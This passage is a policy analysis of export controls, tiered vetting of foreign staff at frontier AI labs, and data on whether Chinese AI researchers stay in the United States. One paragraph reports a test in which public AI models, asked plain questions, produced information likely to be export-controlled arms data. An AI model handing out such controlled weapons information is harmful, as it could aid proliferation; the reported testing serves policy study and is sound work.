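Support is broad, but it depends on the question. In a June 2026 Gallup poll, only 31% wanted more immigration in general, while 35% wanted no change and 29% wanted less. Most Democrats and independents thought immigration was good for science and technology jobs, but most Republicans did not. Rasmussen found many voters angry about how many foreign workers companies hire, though most approved of the visa. In October 2025, 71% of voters rejected the idea that Americans are unwilling to do computer jobs, according to Napolitan News (2025).

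Kraus concludes that the government could act "without significant political cost". The polls are good evidence that most voters favor skilled immigration, but they don't measure how strongly voters feel about it. A minority who fear for their jobs may care enough to change their vote, which would help explain why Congress has done so little. The questions listed above also don't mention AI or China, so support for admitting a skilled engineer may not extend to a Chinese citizen with access to an unreleased model.

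## The case for keeping foreign researchers under graded access

Lutnick's order treated every foreign person at Anthropic alike, whatever their job. Some people would rather have labs vet staff according to what they can access, with light checks for most and very thorough ones for a few. If labs could make that work, the government would not have to decide whether retaining talent or protecting models and infrastructure matters more.

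Writing in Just Security after Commerce lifted the order, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute proposed a version of graded access for frontier labs. They want every lab whose foreign staff might gain access to controlled information to adopt a technology control plan, with written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions.

### What the plan would contain

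Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used these plans for decades. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, officials who review one look for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A lab that followed Khawam and Schnabel's proposal would go through roughly these steps:

1. Work out which jobs could bring someone into contact with controlled technology, and close that material to everyone else.
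2. Log what employees type into internal models and what the models return.
3. Vet people more deeply the more harm their access could do.
4. Apply for a licence for anyone who will reach technology that is controlled for their country, and keep them off that work until the licence arrives.
5. Keep some people away from the few tasks for which they are unlikely to get a licence.

An AI lab would differ most from a chip firm in what it has to log. A chip firm can record who opened a design file, but an AI lab's internal model can generate controlled information that no file contained, so the lab has to record researchers' exchanges with the model.

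According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute tested whether public models from four leading American developers would produce controlled arms data. It had help from an expert who had classified defence items for the State Department. The institute asked plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test is good evidence that models produce such material but not that the material is accurate.

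An expert may need hours to decide whether a single answer is export-controlled, so a lab couldn't practically classify its logs line by line. The logs would mainly discourage misuse and help the lab reconstruct what happened after an incident. Labs have reason to want that record, because civil liability for export violations is strict, and a developer isn't automatically excused when a user tricks the model into answering.

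For vetting, Khawam and Schnabel borrow from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on defence exports. Under one section, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence technology. Employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business and financial ties. Officials wrote that section for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so a lab in California would be adapting it to a different purpose.

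### Three employees at one lab

Suppose three Chinese citizens on H-1B visas work at the same lab in San Francisco. None has a green card, so all three are foreign persons under export law.

| | Product engineer | Evaluator of unreleased models | Engineer who can move raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Immigration status; government lists of restricted parties | The same, plus travel, contacts and financial ties | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |
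| Licence | Probably none | Needed for tests likely to reveal technology controlled for China | Probably none for the weights at present |
| Limits | No controlled material | Lab logs every prompt and answer; no weapons-related tests | A second person must approve operations on weights |

The plan would hardly affect the product engineer as long as she doesn't use unreleased models. That may be hard to avoid, and anyone who uses an internal version for daily work would need the same checks as the evaluator. Khawam and Schnabel expect most employees to need only the lightest checks, which may be true of a whole company but probably not of its research staff.

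The evaluator's position is the most complicated. He can test a new model's mathematical ability or honesty without a licence, but a cyber evaluation could produce technology that needs one. He would also have to avoid tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, because the State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for Chinese nationals.

The weights engineer would face the closest scrutiny. For jobs like this one, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the criteria for security clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. The two-person rule in the table comes instead from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

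Oddly, current law may require less of the weights engineer than of the evaluator. Even Biden's rule on model weights, since dropped, did not restrict releases to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The lab would therefore vet the weights engineer mostly by choice, though another letter like Lutnick's could quickly change that.

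A Canadian in any of these jobs should face the same kind of questions, but she might not need some of the licences, because there are exceptions for partner countries, which don't include China.

### Licences for one person at a time

The lab would have to file a separate application for each person who needs a licence. Besides a passport and a visa, BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) call for the exact place where the lab will release the technology, what the employee will do with it, and a copy of the lab's control plan. The résumé has to explain any gap in work or study and list all military service, including compulsory service. The lab can also mention family or property in the United States.

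BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if the risk of diversion is acceptable and the employer agrees to the conditions, though officials also consider the policy for the technology involved. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on without authorisation. The employer reports every year on the employee's visa and job, and the licence lapses if the visa does. The employer no longer needs the licence once the employee gets a green card.

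The wait for a licence is a bigger problem than the paperwork. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in July (2026) criticised delays at BIS, where the average processing time for export licences rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, after the Commerce Department lost roughly 20% of its staff. The letter also cited reports that officials were holding some routine applications indefinitely, although the law requires them to decide a case or refer it to the president within 90 days. These figures cover all export licences, so applications for employees may be faster or slower. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) also found that licensing had slowed, and attributed this partly to staff turnover and a government shutdown.

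A two-month wait for access is too long for an evaluator whose lab wants to release a model in six weeks. The lab would probably give the work to someone else, and next time it might do so without applying for access at all.

BIS has avoided this problem for some chip engineers. Its September 2024 controls on advanced technology let foreign employees keep access to much of the technology they already worked with, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) reported. The rules for GAAFET, a transistor design for advanced chips, were stricter for employees from China and certain other countries, but a general licence let them continue their work without applying individually. According to Berkeley Lab, the licence also covered future versions of the same technology.

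A general licence of that kind would suit AI labs because they could keep their Chinese researchers at work while the government received reports on them. But it would not help researchers hired later, so it would do much more to retain talent than to attract it.

The State Department's policy of denial is harder to work around, because a lab can't always tell beforehand whether an answer will fall under Commerce's rules or the arms rules. Khawam and Schnabel would limit the damage by barring Chinese nationals only from work meant to elicit weapons-related material, rather than from the whole model. Even this narrower ban could make models less safe, because labs need skilled people to test for dangerous knowledge. In 2025 four major labs disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argued in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk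 Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be raising the risk.

### Confidential checks under California law

Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. The employer must tell the person what the inquiry will cover, get written consent, and let them request a copy of the report.

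Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, thinks the California law makes foreign-influence checks unworkable. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) said that a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment, because a real spy could learn from it what investigators knew and perhaps how they knew it. He wants Congress to override the law so that technology companies can run these checks.

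Under the Act, a lab can still investigate a candidate's travel or outside income if it shows the candidate the result. The right to a copy also protects innocent people. An investigator could easily confuse two researchers named Wei Zhang, and the one who lost a job because of the error would need to see the report to correct it.

Khawam and Schnabel want a narrower change than Lyons does. Congress would override only the procedural requirements that get in the way, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Alternatively, the government could hold the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect secret sources, but the researcher still couldn't correct an error unless officials offered some kind of appeal.

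Some employers also worry that asking about citizenship breaks anti-discrimination rules. BIS tells them that it needs such details to decide on a licence, and that export rules don't prohibit or regulate the hiring of foreign nationals. Export law therefore doesn't forbid employing a Chinese engineer, but it may restrict what the engineer works on.

### The SL5 Task Force's levels

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach the top of RAND's security scale by 2028 or 2029. Its technical members include security engineers from frontier labs. The first draft of its standard, published in March 2026, assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of model weights.

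| Level | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel; two-person approval of critical operations |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

Thiergart and colleagues would ask more of ordinary staff than Khawam and Schnabel would. Everyone would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the lab would screen them again every 18 months, or every 13 months at level 5. At levels 4 and 5, investigators would also interview the employee and people who know them. Only level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs.

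Restrictions on former employees would be hard to enforce in California, where the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. They are also the part of the standard most likely to deter researchers with other offers.

The levels depend on access, not citizenship, which suits the labs' workforce. In *Security*, a talk given as co-lead of the task force, Thiergart (2025) shared informal impressions that a very high proportion of technical staff were not US citizens and that some might be irreplaceable in critical jobs. Thiergart also thought that government clearances were too slow for the industry and that strict division of information would hinder its work too much.

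But the draft calls private vetting "inherently limited", and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* include how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard and whether California and Illinois law lets labs monitor staff closely. A later web version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two routes for the most sensitive jobs. A lab could run the five levels of screening itself, or it could rely on government investigators for the strongest assurance. The government generally reserves full clearances for citizens, so unless Congress changed the law, the strongest vetting would be least available to the foreign researchers this approach is meant to keep.

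### What government help could add

NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting, and officials have information that a lab can't get. Lyons points out that an employer can't discover that a new hire draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. An intelligence agency might know, or might recognise a harmless-sounding sponsor on a résumé as a front.

Government background checks could work in favour of foreign researchers. A lab that knows nothing about a candidate's old institute in Shanghai may turn the candidate down to be safe, whereas a government check could clear them.

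Government help with screening would also give officials a lot of influence over hiring. Few labs would ignore a secret recommendation to keep someone away from a model, especially if they sell to the government. The White House memorandum sets no standard for these recommendations and provides no way to appeal them. It also doesn't connect the screening to licensing, so a researcher could pass a government check and still wait two months for a license from Commerce.

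### Insiders whom vetting would miss

People who put protection first object that vetting can't detect loyalties that form later or connections that the candidate doesn't know about. A researcher can pass every check honestly and be threatened a year later through a parent in Wuhan. According to Lyons, people who join Chinese talent programmes often don't know that the programmes are state-backed.

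Graded access doesn't rely on vetting alone. Under the SL5 draft, a coerced engineer who works with model weights would need a colleague's approval to access them. Even if the other defences failed, the connection out of the secure area would be physically too slow to copy the weights out. Both limits would work just as well against an American engineer who needs money.

This reply is strong for weights but much weaker for algorithmic insights. A log of prompts doesn't record what someone explains to an old classmate over dinner. A lab could give fewer people the whole method, but that would reduce productivity, as Thiergart warned.

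Lyons also proposes that Chinese researchers who are being coerced could report it and receive protection, possibly including immigration benefits, instead of prosecution. The president could also designate particular talent programmes and front organisations, and knowingly taking money from them would become a crime. A lab could then dismiss someone for taking that money rather than for their nationality. Congress would have to pass both measures, and a researcher whose parents are still in China might not dare to report coercion.

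### Exclusion by nationality in practice

Critics from the other side object that a graded system would still shut out Chinese researchers and would require more paperwork than a ban. The arms rules treat "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals as a warning sign, and nearly everyone who grew up in China has such contact because they phone their parents. A lab that applied this test mechanically would exclude almost as many Chinese researchers as a ban would.

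Employers also have reasons to be cautious before any test begins. The law firm Buchalter (2026) advises them to assess each foreign worker's citizenship and withhold controlled material until they have settled the licensing question. Mondaq's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* notes that a company sponsoring an H-1B worker must tell the immigration authorities whether that person needs an export licence, so the issue comes up early. A mistake can also be expensive, so a careful company lawyer might prefer the Canadian candidate. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* records about $324 million in penalties in the 2025 calendar year, an eighteenfold increase.

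Khawam and Schnabel answer that conduct and contacts should decide each case, and that a good plan limits licences to a small set of jobs. For this to work, officials would have to publish guidance that labs could rely on to distinguish a weekly call home from a continuing tie to a military institute. They have not done so for AI. The arms rules would still bar Chinese nationals from some evaluations because of their nationality, however well a lab designed its plan.

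Even with these obstacles, graded access is not as bad as a ban. The Chinese product engineer keeps her job almost unchanged, and the evaluator keeps most of his. Researchers from India, Canada or Europe face fewer of the obstacles, so graded access is far better for them than a ban like Lutnick's.

### The record of defence and chip firms

Companies in other industries have long used control plans, which is good evidence that companies can run them, but Khawam and Schnabel cite no figures on how many secrets those companies protected or how many employees they retained.

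Official audits don't show whether engineers pass anything on after a licence is approved. The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 licence applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found that none broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China Report Says*. But the audit tested only whether officials followed their own procedures.

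Losses are hard to count because companies rarely have to report them. Lyons told the Senate that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, though he believes there are thousands of incidents. He cites the chipmaker Micron, which estimated its losses at up to $8.75 billion after employees passed its memory technology to a Chinese state-backed company. Lyons doesn't describe Micron's controls, so it's unclear from his account whether a good plan would have prevented the theft.

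Defence firms are a poor guide to retention because the State Department's policy of denial keeps Chinese nationals out of much of their work. Chip firms are more like AI labs, but they have had looser rules for some technology. Since October 2022, companies have not needed a licence to release certain advanced chip technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. If chip firms kept their Chinese engineers, this exemption may have helped as much as any control plan.

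BIS may already hold some of the missing evidence. When an employee with a licence leaves, the employer must report the departure and, if known, the reason and whether the person is going abroad. Totals from those reports would show how many licensed engineers left the country, and a comparison with similar engineers who needed no licence could suggest whether the controls drove them out.

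## Do security and visa restrictions drive AI researchers away?

Analysts lack totals from the licence reports that employers send to BIS, so they have had to use conference papers, surveys and lists of names to work out who left. Nearly all their evidence concerns people from China, the largest foreign group in American AI and the one that security rules affect most. Most Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed, but a growing share of China's AI graduates build their careers in China. It is much harder to tell how much American policy contributed to either trend.

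### What became of 100 researchers

The most direct evidence on retention comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), which the Carnegie Endowment published. They went back to the 675 authors whom MacroPolo had sampled from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Exactly 100 of those authors had a first degree from China and were at a US institution in 2019. Six years later, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 were:

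- 87 were still at US institutions (41 at companies, 40 as professors and six as doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers).
- Ten were at Chinese companies or universities.
- Three were in other countries.

That is a loss of a little over 2% a year. Sheehan found it "honestly quite surprising" that the country had kept so many, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Studies of other sciences had found that departures rose sharply over the same years.

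Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a PhD stayed long term, which is close to the 87% in the 2019 sample. But that sample had only 100 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, which is compatible with no decline or with a decline of about ten points. The two groups also differ, because the older figure is for new PhDs, while many people in the 2019 sample already had established careers.

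The study's timing limits what we can learn from it about policy. The sample dates from December 2019, a year after the Justice Department began its crackdown on Chinese espionage in research, so anyone who left in that first year is missing from it. The $100,000 H-1B fee was less than three months old when Sheehan and Zhuang published in December 2025.

The study also had no comparison group. If it had followed 100 British or Indian researchers over the same six years, and 95 had stayed, the Chinese losses would look more like an effect of policy. As it is, nobody can say how many of the 13 left because of restrictions and how many would have left anyway, for a better job or to be near their parents.

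The ten who returned to China were unusually accomplished. Two founded start-ups, two took senior roles at big technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, who wrote widely cited papers during his PhD at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download, and American start-ups build products on them. Even when few researchers leave, they can include people whom the United States would very much have liked to keep.

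### The China Initiative

People who think restrictions drive scientists away usually cite the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft. Among other things, investigators checked whether academics with federal grants had disclosed their ties to Chinese institutions. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. The department dropped the programme's name in February 2022. The next day, the editorial *The China Initiative must end* objected that the department was not winding down any of its 2,000 open cases.

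*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), the main study of the Initiative's effects, covers all fields of science rather than AI in particular. It tracks scientists of Chinese origin through the institutional addresses on more than 2.3 million papers, and finds a steady increase in the number moving from the United States back to China. Kim's *Coming Home*, a post for a think tank on US–China relations, gives yearly figures based on the study's journal version.

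| Year | Scientists of Chinese descent who left the US | Share who went to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 900 | 48% |
| 2015 | About 1,400 | About 55% |
| 2021 | 2,621 | 67% |

Departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began, but that increase can't all be attributed to the Initiative because departures had already been rising for years. If they had kept growing after 2015 by the same percentage each year as before, about 2,400 scientists would have left in 2021. If they had kept growing by the same number each year, about 2,000 would have left. The actual figure was therefore between 10% and 30% above trend, or roughly 240 to 620 people.

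This calculation is rough because Kim's figure for 2015 is approximate and the pandemic disrupted 2020 and 2021 independently of any prosecutions. The counts also don't account for changes in the number of Chinese scientists working in the United States. If that number grew, some of the increase in departures would have happened even if each scientist had been no more likely to leave.

Xie and colleagues' method also covers only people who publish, so it would miss an engineer who left an AI lab without having written a paper.

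They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. According to Kim, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applications for federal grants. The survey is better evidence about causes than the migration counts, because respondents described their fears about federal investigations directly, but it is weaker evidence about how many people leave. Many people who consider moving abroad never do, frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and no one had asked the same questions before 2018.

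The effect may be smaller in AI than in other sciences. The Initiative's academic cases were often about federal grants. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed, nearly half worked for companies, which don't need such grants to do research. Many AI researchers could also earn far more at an American technology company than a chemist could at a university. But the 40 who became professors were in much the same position as the people Xie and colleagues surveyed.

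Restrictions can also reduce the country's research output without making anyone leave. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after the investigations, and their publications had less impact. The researchers also interviewed 12 scientists, two of whom had lost their NIH funding for several years. The study comes closer to isolating the effect of a policy than the migration counts do, because it focuses on the people the investigations were most likely to affect. But it doesn't measure whether those scientists left the country, and it isn't about AI.

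Government data on new PhDs suggest that retention has declined modestly across the sciences. According to the Quincy Institute, 85% to 95% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering from the early 2000s to the late 2010s were still in the United States at least five years later. Supporters of putting talent first cite an 83% stay rate for people who graduated during the Initiative or just before it. That rate is two to twelve points lower, depending on the earlier year used for comparison, and the pandemic fell in the middle of that period.

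The pressure on academics may be returning. In June 2026 the lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Most had not led to charges. A lawyer who represents people under investigation will meet many of them, so his remark is evidence that the investigations exist but not of how many there are.

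### Fewer arrivals, or more researchers at home?

The data on attraction look much worse for the United States. Ma and Yang found that 69% of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors were working in China in 2025. The share was 57% in 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and a little over a third in 2019. An earlier analysis of the 2018 conference, described in MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem*, found that only about a quarter of the Chinese authors were working in China and most of the others were in the United States.

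This could mean that fewer Chinese researchers come to America, or that as many come as before while many more stay in China and get papers accepted. The table shows the shares alongside the size of the conference. The last row is the share of authors at US institutions multiplied by the share of those authors who have Chinese first degrees.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
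| Authors with Chinese first degrees | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Authors working at US institutions | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Chinese-educated authors in the US, as a share of all authors | 16% | 16–17% | 12–14% |

Chinese-educated researchers in the United States have fallen only slightly as a share of all authors while the conference has grown about fourfold, so their number must have at least roughly tripled. Some of that growth comes from people who already lived in America and now publish more, so it doesn't prove that arrivals rose. But it makes it unlikely that Chinese researchers have stopped coming. Most of the change in the shares comes from the enormous growth in research done in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an estimate by the data company Digital Science that China now has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe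 combined.

Sheehan and Zhuang read the earlier data more pessimistically. They saw signs that the United States had become less attractive to new arrivals, because Chinese authors' share of the conference had jumped by 2022 while more of them were choosing to stay at home. They cautioned that their evidence was limited, but their worry is reasonable. The United States once got more than half of China's best AI researchers and now gets about a quarter of a much larger group. Whether that is a decline depends on whether one looks at the number of researchers or the share.

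Ma and Yang suggest that more graduates stay in China because jobs in the Chinese AI industry are easier to find and tighter visa rules make it harder to move to America. They don't try to measure how much each reason contributed. The share of Chinese-educated authors working outside both China and the United States was between 7% and 10% in 2019 and still between about 6% and 10% in 2025. If American visa rules had been the main obstacle, more researchers would presumably have gone to countries such as Canada, Britain or Singapore. Instead the growth was in China, which suggests that good jobs at home were a large part of the reason. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other countries may also have made entry harder, and students whom America refuses may prefer staying in China to moving to a third country.

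The decline may also have started before the restrictions. The University of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* finds that the United States has retained a falling share of top AI researchers since 2009, nine years before the China Initiative, and that it trained about 30% of top AI researchers until 2016 but less than 20% since 2020. These figures cover researchers of every nationality, so they don't contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding for one group of Chinese researchers, but they make it harder to blame either trend mainly on policies that began in 2018.

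India is a useful comparison because American security rules do not target Indians, though the green card queue affects them most. Ma and Yang found that the share of Indian AI talent working in the United States also fell between 2022 and 2025. Slow immigration procedures may deter people even when nobody suspects them of spying, but the decline could also reflect more countries being able to offer good AI jobs.

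### What the 30-to-1 ratio compares

In October 2026, the most quoted number in this debate seemed to show the United States easily winning the competition for AI researchers. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) carried a summary saying that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported that only one researcher "made the reverse move" from the United States to China.

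Ma and Yang's 30-to-1 ratio compares people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with people with American first degrees who work in China. It doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers stay in America for each one who goes home. Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree in Beijing and his doctorate in Pittsburgh before returning to China, is on neither side of the ratio. A Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley and then returned to work in Shanghai would count as an American-origin researcher in China.

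The drop from a ratio of 46 to 1 in 2022 is very weak evidence that China is catching up, because the 2022 sample was small. It had only 867 authors, of whom roughly 140 were Chinese-educated and working in the United States, so a ratio of 46 to 1 would have come from about three American-educated people in China. Two more such people in the sample would have brought the ratio close to its 2025 level. The 2025 ratio is more reliable because it comes from a much larger sample.

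Two of Ma and Yang's other figures also need care:

- They report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of sampled authors working in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, so they describe moves over whole careers, not during 2025.
- They put American retention at 89%, but this is the share of people with American first degrees who work in the United States. It says nothing about how many foreign researchers stay.

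The New York Times article's main finding, which doesn't depend on the ratio, is that China still struggles to recruit researchers from other countries despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous research grants. According to the summary in The Star's reprint, China's AI boom is keeping local researchers at home. China therefore competes with the United States mainly for Chinese researchers, both those who never left and those who might return. A French or Indian researcher who gives up on the United States is more likely to go somewhere other than China.

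### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

The careers of DeepSeek's staff seem to differ from those of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found affiliations for 271 of them. Just over half of those 271, 145 people, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

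Johnston and Zegart's 70.3% comes from a sample of people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, so most of them were in China. A Tsinghua graduate who went to Stanford and then joined Google would have had almost no chance of being included. Someone who studied Google's authors the same way would find that most of the Chinese graduates among them had stayed in America. The 70.3% is therefore not a rate of return, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed in America.

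They also found that most of the 13 contributors who had spent at least five years in the United States returned to China, and that how long they had stayed did not predict whether they went back. This finding has the same problem. It covers only 13 people, all chosen because they later contributed to DeepSeek, so it can't show whether longer stays make researchers more likely to settle in the United States.

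The study is much better evidence of what China can do without American training. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had never held a position outside China. Johnston and Zegart also found that the 80 contributors with some American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, and that most of them are now in China. They see this as an American failure to retain talent. It may be, but their data don't include anyone's reason for going home. Some may have left over a visa and others for a job at DeepSeek.

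### Since 2025

Most of the measures that worry universities and labs date from 2025 or later, so the data barely reflect their effects. IANS points out that researchers at NeurIPS in December 2025 had usually decided where to study several years earlier.

Enrolment responds faster. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to the Quincy Institute. The Institute of International Education (IIE) counted about 266,000 Chinese students in 2024–25. Almost all of that fall came during the pandemic and the years after it, before Trump returned to office. In autumn 2025 American colleges told the IIE that they had 17% fewer new international students than a year earlier. A drop this sudden is more likely to reflect visa policy than slow changes in China's economy, and many colleges blamed visa problems. But all these figures include undergraduates and students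 of every subject, and the 17% drop covers students from every country, so they don't show how many future AI researchers were lost.

Journalists have also kept lists of scientists who moved to China, most of which have little to do with AI:

| List | Whom it counts | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, 2025 | At least 85 scientists who left US jobs for Chinese institutions since the start of 2024 | "Over half a dozen" |
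| New York Post, July 2026 | At least 105 scientists since 2024 | Not counted separately; nearly half of those in the past year work in biotechnology and medicine |
| South China Morning Post, July 2026 | Ten scientists and experts who left the US or UK in 2026 | Not counted separately |

CNN published its list in McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong's *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining*, and the New York Post published its list in *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026). The shortest list is the South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026). None of these lists can be used to calculate a departure rate. Xie and colleagues' figures imply that about 1,750 scientists of Chinese descent moved from the United States to China in 2021 alone, so the journalists evidently found only the most prominent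 cases.

McCarthy and colleagues found that more than half of the 85 researchers they counted moved in 2025, and Kim takes this as a sign that the trend is accelerating. It may be, but reporters were also paying more attention to such moves by then, and CNN noted that many of the moves were under way before Trump took office. The Post's list includes Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying to the government about his Chinese ties. The conviction must have made it hard for him to continue his career in America, so his move is partly a result of enforcement, though not a typical one.

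### What draws people to China, and what keeps them there

Policy is one of several reasons researchers give for leaving. Liu Jun, a statistician who moved from Harvard to Tsinghua University, told McCarthy and colleagues that he returned for family reasons. The mathematician Zhang Yitang, who had worked in the United States since 1985, linked his move to the country's worsening relations with China. Lu Wuyuan, a protein chemist, left the University of Maryland for Shanghai after an NIH investigation into his links with China. Of the three, only Lu clearly left after a security measure.

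Family may matter more as China's only children reach middle age. Kim points out that the one-child policy produced about 150 million of them, and that the oldest now have parents in their sixties and seventies with no one else to look after them. In a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering programmes, 41% of those who planned to return gave family as their main reason, the most common answer.

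About equal numbers of students in that survey meant to stay and to go home. Kim contrasts this with the period from 2005 to 2015, when 87% of Chinese PhD graduates intended to stay. But the earlier figure covers people who had finished a doctorate, while the later one covers students who might still change their minds, so the real change was probably smaller. Students in the survey who reported discrimination were also 4.6 times more likely to plan a return. This fits the view that a hostile climate pushes people out, though students who already want to leave may also be more likely to describe an incident as discrimination.

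Chinese employers now offer researchers much more than they did ten years ago. Ma described the shift as both push and pull, and credited companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot with building a "formidable" industry, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese researchers can now train advanced models without moving abroad or working in a second language. China spent more than $780 billion on research and development in 2023, not far behind America's $823 billion.

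The Chinese government adds its own incentives:

- The Qiming programme recruits top researchers for technology companies and usually requires a doctorate and foreign work experience. In summer 2025 it held an extra round only for people from the United States and Europe, which one of its recruiters called "unprecedented".
- The national science foundation opened a second round of grants for promising young researchers from overseas in July 2025.
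- The K visa, which began in October 2025, lets young science and technology specialists come without an employer's sponsorship.
- Universities compete as well. Wuhan University promised to match national grants of up to 3 million yuan (over $400,000), and specialists in robotics, AI or network security could earn the most from its research funds.

These programmes make it harder to measure the effect of American policy, because China expanded them just as the United States tightened its rules. If a researcher is refused a visa and receives a Qiming offer in the same summer, both may have influenced the decision. Yu Xie, who led the China Initiative study, said Chinese universities saw the American changes as "a gift from Trump". More than 1,000 academics went further in a July 2025 letter against reviving the Initiative, claiming it had helped Chinese recruitment more than any of Beijing's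 own talent programmes. No study compares the two effects, so the claim is best read as a warning.

China also makes it harder for some of its people to leave. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. If such limits spread, a rising share of researchers in China will no longer be a sign that they prefer to work there. But the limits can't explain much of the rise so far, because they seem to affect few people, and most of the researchers who worked in China in 2025 had settled there before these reports appeared.

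### How large an effect the evidence supports

The evidence supports a small effect on Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States. If about 90 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample would normally have stayed, the country lost about three more than expected between 2019 and 2025. Given the sample size, the real additional loss could be anywhere from none to about 11 in 100. The pandemic, family ties and better jobs in China also contributed to this loss, so American restrictions alone probably account for only part of it. Nothing in the data resembles the mass departure that some critics of the China Initiative feared.

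The effect on science as a whole looks larger. The Initiative may have contributed to a few hundred extra departures a year by 2021, on top of an existing trend of researchers returning to China. Based on the surveys, fear of investigation was probably one of the causes. But applying the 75% rise to AI would exaggerate the Initiative's effect, both by ignoring the earlier trend and by assuming that engineers at Google faced the same pressures as professors with federal grants.

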